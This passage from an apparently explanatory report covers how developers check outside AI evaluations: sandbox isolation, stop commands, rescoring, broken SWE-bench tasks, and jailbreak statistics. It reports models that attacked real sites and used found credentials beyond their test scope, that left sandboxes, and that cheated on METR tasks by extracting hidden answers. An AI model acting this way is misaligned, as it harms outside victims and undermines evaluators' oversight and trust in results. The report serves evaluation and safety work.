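Some evidence suggests that clear limits help. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident from points during the attack, the model acted against the real site in about 69% of cases. A forceful note saying that access was prohibited reduced this to zero. But the effect can wear off. A reminder of the scope made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time if it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a later Anthropic experiment in which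 models that knew the sandbox's rules left it 68–96% less often. Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter of tests. Written limits are easy to add and worth including, but they can't replace a sealed network.

Anthropic's practices on solvable tasks would not have prevented the January incident, because the model broke its target after the run began. A working stop command probably would have prevented it, since the model tried to use one. Larkfield could add a test to its own list in which, before the first run, somebody tells the model to give up and checks that the run ends.

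### OpenAI's review and the government guidance

On 4 August, OpenAI responded to the incidents by promising to review how it identifies higher-risk outside evaluations, agrees on their scope, and assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. It also promised to set expectations for isolation, handling credentials, monitoring and when to stop a run. Isolation would have prevented the incident at Irregular. Rules on credentials might have limited it, because OpenAI's model found credentials and used them to operate the site it had attacked.

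This list covered topics without setting rules, so an evaluator could not have used it to configure a machine. But OpenAI also planned clearer procedures for notifying people and escalating incidents, which Anthropic's five practices do not include. Those procedures would not have prevented any of the break-ins, but they could help other clients and victims find out sooner.

NIST and two other US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published broader voluntary guidance on 16 October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit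 misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". It is sensible for evaluators to assume the same rather than rely on one setting being correct.

The agencies recommend a strict list of permitted network addresses, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also say operators can plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone beyond its limits, and should check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent. A decoy would suit Norwick's tests because a model that touches it has clearly left the exercise, regardless of how it explains this in its reasoning.

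TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that NIST's guidance is for organisations that train, test or deploy agents, while the victims were doing none of these. It also criticises Google for taking roughly four months to confirm the May incidents. The first criticism is only partly fair, because the guidance includes coordinating with affected parties. But an outside company can't prepare for an evaluation it knows nothing about, so more of the responsibility falls on the developer and evaluator.

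### What a test loses without the internet

Real attackers use the internet to find tools, look up software flaws and set up accounts. Irregular argues that cutting off internet access can make a test too unrealistic to serve its purpose. If a model fails an offline exercise because it lacks a tool that anyone could download, its score will understate what it could do for a criminal.

UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access for this reason in an evaluation that began on 25 July. In the prompt, it identified the simulated networks that the models could attack and named several out-of-scope systems, but it didn't explain what internet use was allowed. UK AISI later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which among other things used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Monitoring detected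 unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days into the evaluation, and UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour.

Anthropic's rules allow internet access when a test needs it. In those cases, the company and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. An evaluator could also keep local copies of common tools and reference pages, or allow only approved addresses through a gateway. Local copies are safer, but the model can find only what the evaluator included. A gateway gives the model more freedom, but an approved site may let users upload files or send messages, so the evaluator would have to block those functions too.

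A developer can estimate how much an offline test understates a model's ability by running part of the evaluation both offline and through a monitored gateway. Suppose Norwick gives Larkfield's model 50 attempts each way, and it succeeds in 10 offline (20%) and 18 through the gateway (36%). With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. But if Larkfield's limit is 30%, the offline score alone would have been misleading, and more runs through the gateway would be worth the extra supervision.

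## Checking the reported results and deciding how far to rely on them

Norwick might test Larkfield's model safely, on a sealed network with careful monitoring, and still count the results wrongly or use tasks that no model could solve. Larkfield's in-house checking team can look for mistakes like these in five steps. It compares the result with Larkfield's own tests, has someone repeat part of Norwick's work, asks how hard Norwick tried to get the model's best performance, checks the tasks and scoring, and considers whether Norwick's data support its conclusion. The comparison takes the least work, so it makes sense to start there.

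### Comparing the result with the developer's own tests

If Norwick's score is far from what the team expected, the two tests may have been different, even if they have the same name. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that the results reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 came from an early version of a virology test, with slightly different questions from the final one. Google gave confidence intervals for its score but no human scores to compare it with, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

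Different harnesses can produce different scores even on identical questions. OpenAI cites CORE-Bench, a test for AI agents, where switching harnesses changed both the measured performance and the cost. If a developer and an evaluator use different harnesses, the developer might therefore wrongly accuse the evaluator of poor work.

The developer's own score may also be wrong. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's published results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. A mismatch between the scores therefore gives Larkfield a reason to investigate both tests, but doesn't show who made the mistake.

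### Repeating part of the evaluator's work

To back-check an AI evaluation, someone can rescore a random sample of the existing transcripts or rerun the model on a random sample of the tasks.

Rescoring transcripts takes fewer resources and is easier to interpret, because both scorers look at the same runs. If Norwick scored 10% of its runs wrongly, a random sample of 30 transcripts has about a 96% chance of including at least one error. If it scored only 2% wrongly, the chance falls to 45%, but errors that rare will seldom change a decision.

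Running the model again can reveal mistakes that a transcript doesn't show, but models don't behave the same way every time. If a model solves a task half the time, two runs will disagree half the time even when nobody has made a mistake. The team should compare success rates across the whole sample instead. If Norwick reported 24 successes in 60 runs (40%) and the team gets 10 in 30 (33%), chance could easily explain the difference, but it could hardly explain a result of 3 in 30 (10%).

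The Frontier Model Forum says assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a limit. They often find errors in the code, biased scoring, or a model that reacts strongly to small changes in the prompt. The Forum is describing outsiders who check a developer's tests, but the same should apply when a developer checks an outsider's tests. Larkfield should also check some runs chosen at random, because wrong scores that look normal would otherwise go unchecked.

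If the tasks are secret, Larkfield can choose run numbers from the list and ask Norwick to repeat those runs while Larkfield's engineer checks the model version and counts the attempts. But Norwick would probably repeat its scoring mistakes. A reviewer both sides trust could read the transcripts instead, much as an independent agency repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat.

### Whether the evaluator got the model's best performance

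The team should ask Norwick whether the model was still improving when it ran out of tokens or attempts. If it was, OpenAI recommends describing the score as a lower bound. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better in long cyber exercises when the harness used compaction, which keeps the important parts of a long interaction. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model.

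The team should also ask how many tasks the model refused. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, well below OpenAI's warning line of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and partial answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. The higher figure is deliberately cautious, since a model that refuses a question might not know the answer. Larkfield could offer Norwick a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which would give a better estimate.

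### How METR's scoring of cheating changed its estimate

In June 2026, METR published three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, all from the same runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It then estimated the model's time horizon at 50% reliability.

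METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests were. METR's estimate depended on how it counted runs like these:

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
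|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all: it drops those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The choice of how to count cheating can change the result substantially. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator drops those runs. METR is looking for the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so each choice gives a different length. Dropping runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate, the one that drops them, has a very wide interval.

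The best way to score cheating depends on what the developer wants to know. Counting it as failure shows what the model achieved within the rules, but may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task without cheating. If the developer is worried about models that break out of test environments, the cheating is itself evidence of a dangerous skill. METR thinks its prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have seen less cheating.

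METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research. This seems reasonable, but OpenAI supplied those benchmark scores and had to approve METR's post. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions or tone, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

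If Norwick had sent Larkfield only the 11.3-hour score, Larkfield should have asked how many runs involved cheating and what the score would be under the other two methods. Larkfield's decision would be the same under all three methods if its limit were 10 hours, but would depend entirely on the scoring method if its limit were 40 hours.

### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench

Faulty tasks can survive a careful review. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with hidden tests that determine whether a model's code fixes each problem. OpenAI created it in 2024 from 1,699 older problems. Three experts independently reviewed each one, and OpenAI removed those they found faulty.

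OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, most often tests that were too strict. For example, one problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions that used another name.

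The second review covered only 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI chose those problems because o3 often failed them. It found about 82 faulty problems, which is 59% of those reviewed and 16% of the whole set. The other 362 problems may also include faulty ones, because reviewing a model's failures helps find tests that reject correct answers but can easily miss tests that accept wrong ones. The best published score was then 80.9%, so faulty problems could have accounted for most of what the best model still got wrong.

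OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents then reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of all public tasks. In a separate review of the flagged tasks, human engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so some of those may be broken too.

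*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by an outsider who audited the whole set, reports a lower figure, with 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. The two audits don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests could accept incomplete work, which its engineers found were 9.4% of the total.

The best models scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so the best models must have passed some broken tasks. Weak tests explain part of this, but some models may also have found the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

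Norwick could keep a few impossible tasks in its secret set, because a model that solves them has probably seen the answers or cheated. OpenAI first suspected that its models had seen SWE-bench Verified in training when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible.

Larkfield should also ask for a review of some failed runs, to find tests that are too strict, and some successful runs, to find cheating and tests that are too weak. OpenAI found a fault in one of its own biology tests by reading transcripts. The model was supposed to work out which of five proteins would bind to a target without knowing how many would. Some early versions of Astra inferred that only one would, because a setting's name included "single_true".

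### Conclusions that go beyond the data

A correct score can still lead to a wrong conclusion. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 56% on 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, while 36 human experts had averaged 22%. This does not show that Astra could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, because the test only required identifying which statements about an experiment were true. A beginner might understand the model's advice and still be unable to carry it out. OpenAI applies its stricter biology safeguards as a precaution and says that further laboratory studies might change its assessment.

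Larkfield's virologist could ask Norwick to state what its test leaves out. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring and list what they have excluded. It also warns that automated scoring can push evaluators towards skills that a computer can easily grade.

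Larkfield should also check which version of the model the conclusion covers. If Norwick tested release candidate 3 and Larkfield changed its filters afterwards, the result may not apply to the version that customers get.

### What "nothing found" means

Suppose Norwick makes 300 attempts to jailbreak Larkfield's model and none succeeds. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be only about 5%. Larkfield can therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper bound.

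A 1% success rate understates the risk from real attackers, because they can keep trying. At that rate, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Red-team attempts are also rarely independent. One person may try the same idea 30 times with slightly different wording, and if the idea doesn't work, most variations won't either. If Norwick's 300 attempts used only ten different ideas, they might provide little more evidence than ten independent attempts. The upper bound would then be about 26% rather than 1%.

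The system may also change during the test. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, it attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI attacked again. This is a good way to improve safeguards, but failed attacks on an early prototype don't count as attempts on the final version.

An average success rate can also hide how much success depends on the scenario. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success against Astra in 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, each would succeed about 0.6% of the time, and 100 attempts would produce at least one success about 45% of the time. But if attacks always succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, 100 attempts would still succeed in only 8.5% of scenarios. A developer needs results for each scenario to tell these possibilities apart.

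Even 300 independent attempts would show only how well those attackers did. According to Transformer, UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find their universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. They used OpenAI's coding agent to build a tool that kept the attack going throughout a conversation. Less skilled people could easily have made 300 attempts without thinking of this, and the calculation would have given the same upper bound of 1%.

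The same problem arises when an evaluator looks for signs that a model has harmful aims. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was.

When Norwick finds no serious flaws, it can make its report much more useful by describing its search. For example, it could write, "Four people spent 80 hours on release candidate 3. They made 300 attempts based on 12 ideas and found no serious jailbreak." Larkfield could then read that alongside the share of planted flaws that Norwick found.

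### Using two teams to estimate what both missed

If two red teams attack the same system separately, a developer can estimate how many flaws neither found. Suppose Norwick finds 40 flaws and a second team finds 30, including 12 that Norwick also found. The second team found 12 of Norwick's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, its 30 flaws suggest a total of

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

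One team found 40 flaws and the other found 30, including 12 that both found. Together, they found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws. The overlap suggests a total of about 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100, so about 42 remain unseen. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count how many of the next catch have marks.

The estimate is quite uncertain because it depends heavily on the 12 shared flaws. Even if all the assumptions hold, the total could plausibly be from about 65 to 130.

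The main assumption is that a flaw one team finds is no easier than average for the other team to find. This is often wrong, since both teams tend to find the easy flaws. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 80 hard ones, which each team has a 10% chance of finding. Each team would find about 26 flaws, and about 17 of those would be the same. Together they would find about 35, leaving about 65 unfound, but the formula would estimate a total of about 40 flaws, which implies that only about 5 remain.

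The estimate can also be too high. If one team specialises in long conversations and the other in rare languages, they will find few of the same flaws even if together they have found most of them. The overlap will also look too small if the teams describe the same flaw differently and nobody notices, so someone at Larkfield should match the findings by reproducing them. Larkfield should also keep the teams from sharing ideas until both have finished, because sharing would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

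Since both teams are likely to find the easy flaws, Larkfield should usually treat the estimate of unseen flaws as a minimum. An estimate of 42 is a good reason to keep looking, but an estimate of 5 is much weaker evidence that the system is safe.

### When the developer and evaluator disagree

Suppose Norwick reports nine jailbreaks and Larkfield can reproduce only six. They should first exchange transcripts of the other three, because the explanation may be simple. Norwick may have used an older version of the model for two of them, and Larkfield's staff may have ended the third conversation too early.

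If the transcripts don't settle the matter, Norwick and Larkfield should rerun the disputed jailbreaks several times each on one agreed version of the model. They should decide beforehand how many successes would confirm a jailbreak. Rerunning won't help if they disagree on a question of judgement, such as whether an answer would really help an attacker. In that case, they could ask a third party to decide, preferably one they both accepted before the dispute began. If they still disagree, they should publish both views.

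A disagreement between METR and Anthropic shows how much of a dispute this process can settle. METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Here the evaluator was checking the developer's evidence, but the exchange worked in much the same way. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

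Anthropic had written that none of the participants thought so. When METR asked for details, it learned that one participant had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it wrote an updated review without that objection. METR published both versions, which let readers see what had changed and why.

A remaining objection was that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 had chosen it, they might have thought the chance was 1% or 49%, so the survey couldn't show that the risk was very low. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it.

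METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of use in which no one had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Norwick and Larkfield should likewise say whether they disagree about the conclusion or only about the evidence for it. Larkfield may need to delay its release if Norwick thinks the safeguards are weak, but better evidence might be enough if Norwick's only objection is to Larkfield's argument.

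METR graded each objection by how much it affected the conclusion, a practice worth copying because it stops a long list of small complaints from looking like a serious dispute. The arrangement also had weaknesses. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, although it didn't ask for any redactions. More than seven weeks passed between Anthropic sharing its evidence and METR delivering the two reviews, and by then the model was already public, so a developer that wants to settle a disagreement before a release needs to allow time for it.

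### Rely, discount, repeat or replace

After these checks, somebody outside Larkfield's product team has to decide what to do with Norwick's result:

| Decision | When it fits | What Larkfield does |
|---|---|---|
| Rely | The result fits Larkfield's own tests, a back-check supports it, and Norwick has found most planted flaws of the same kind | Uses the score along with its plausible range, and only for the version that Norwick tested |
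| Discount | The work is sound but limited, for example because the budget was small or the attempts used few ideas | Treats a capability score as a lower bound, or keeps extra safeguards after a clean report |
| Repeat | A fault that someone can fix might change the decision, such as broken tasks, the wrong model version or unclear treatment of cheating | Has the affected runs repeated, and restricts the model in the meantime |
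| Replace | Back-checks keep failing, Norwick won't explain a large gap, or it keeps missing planted flaws after a chance to improve | Hires another evaluator, and reviews earlier releases that relied on Norwick |

METR in effect discounted its own estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol by relying on other evidence. Sometimes the developer needs to replace the test rather than the evaluator, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. If Larkfield has no time to repeat a faulty test before release, it should discount the result rather than assume the fault made no difference.

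Larkfield must check results it likes as carefully as results it dislikes, and it could easily fail to do so without meaning to. In Anthropic's survey, five of the 16 employees initially gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. But Anthropic would not have asked the same questions of an employee who had mistakenly given a reassuring answer.

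Rerunning only the bad results can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose Larkfield restricts any model that succeeds in more than 30% of cyber tasks, and its new model's true success rate is 35%. In a test with 40 runs, the model has about a 31% chance of scoring 30% or lower by luck. If Larkfield repeats the test once when the score is too high and keeps the lower score, that chance rises to 53%. With up to two repeats, it rises to 68%.

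Critics have raised a similar concern about the benchmark scores that companies publish. After OpenAI revised some of Astra's scores upwards, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts wondered about "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. The revisions may have an innocent explanation. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI as saying that scores often change just before a launch because the model, harness and grading are still changing. He suggests requiring companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

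Larkfield can protect itself by setting the number of runs before it sees any results, and by combining all the valid runs instead of keeping the best set. If it always did 80 runs and combined them, the model in the example would have only about a 21% chance of scoring 30% or lower. When Larkfield finds a fault in the test, it should rerun every affected task, including the ones where the fault made its model look safer.
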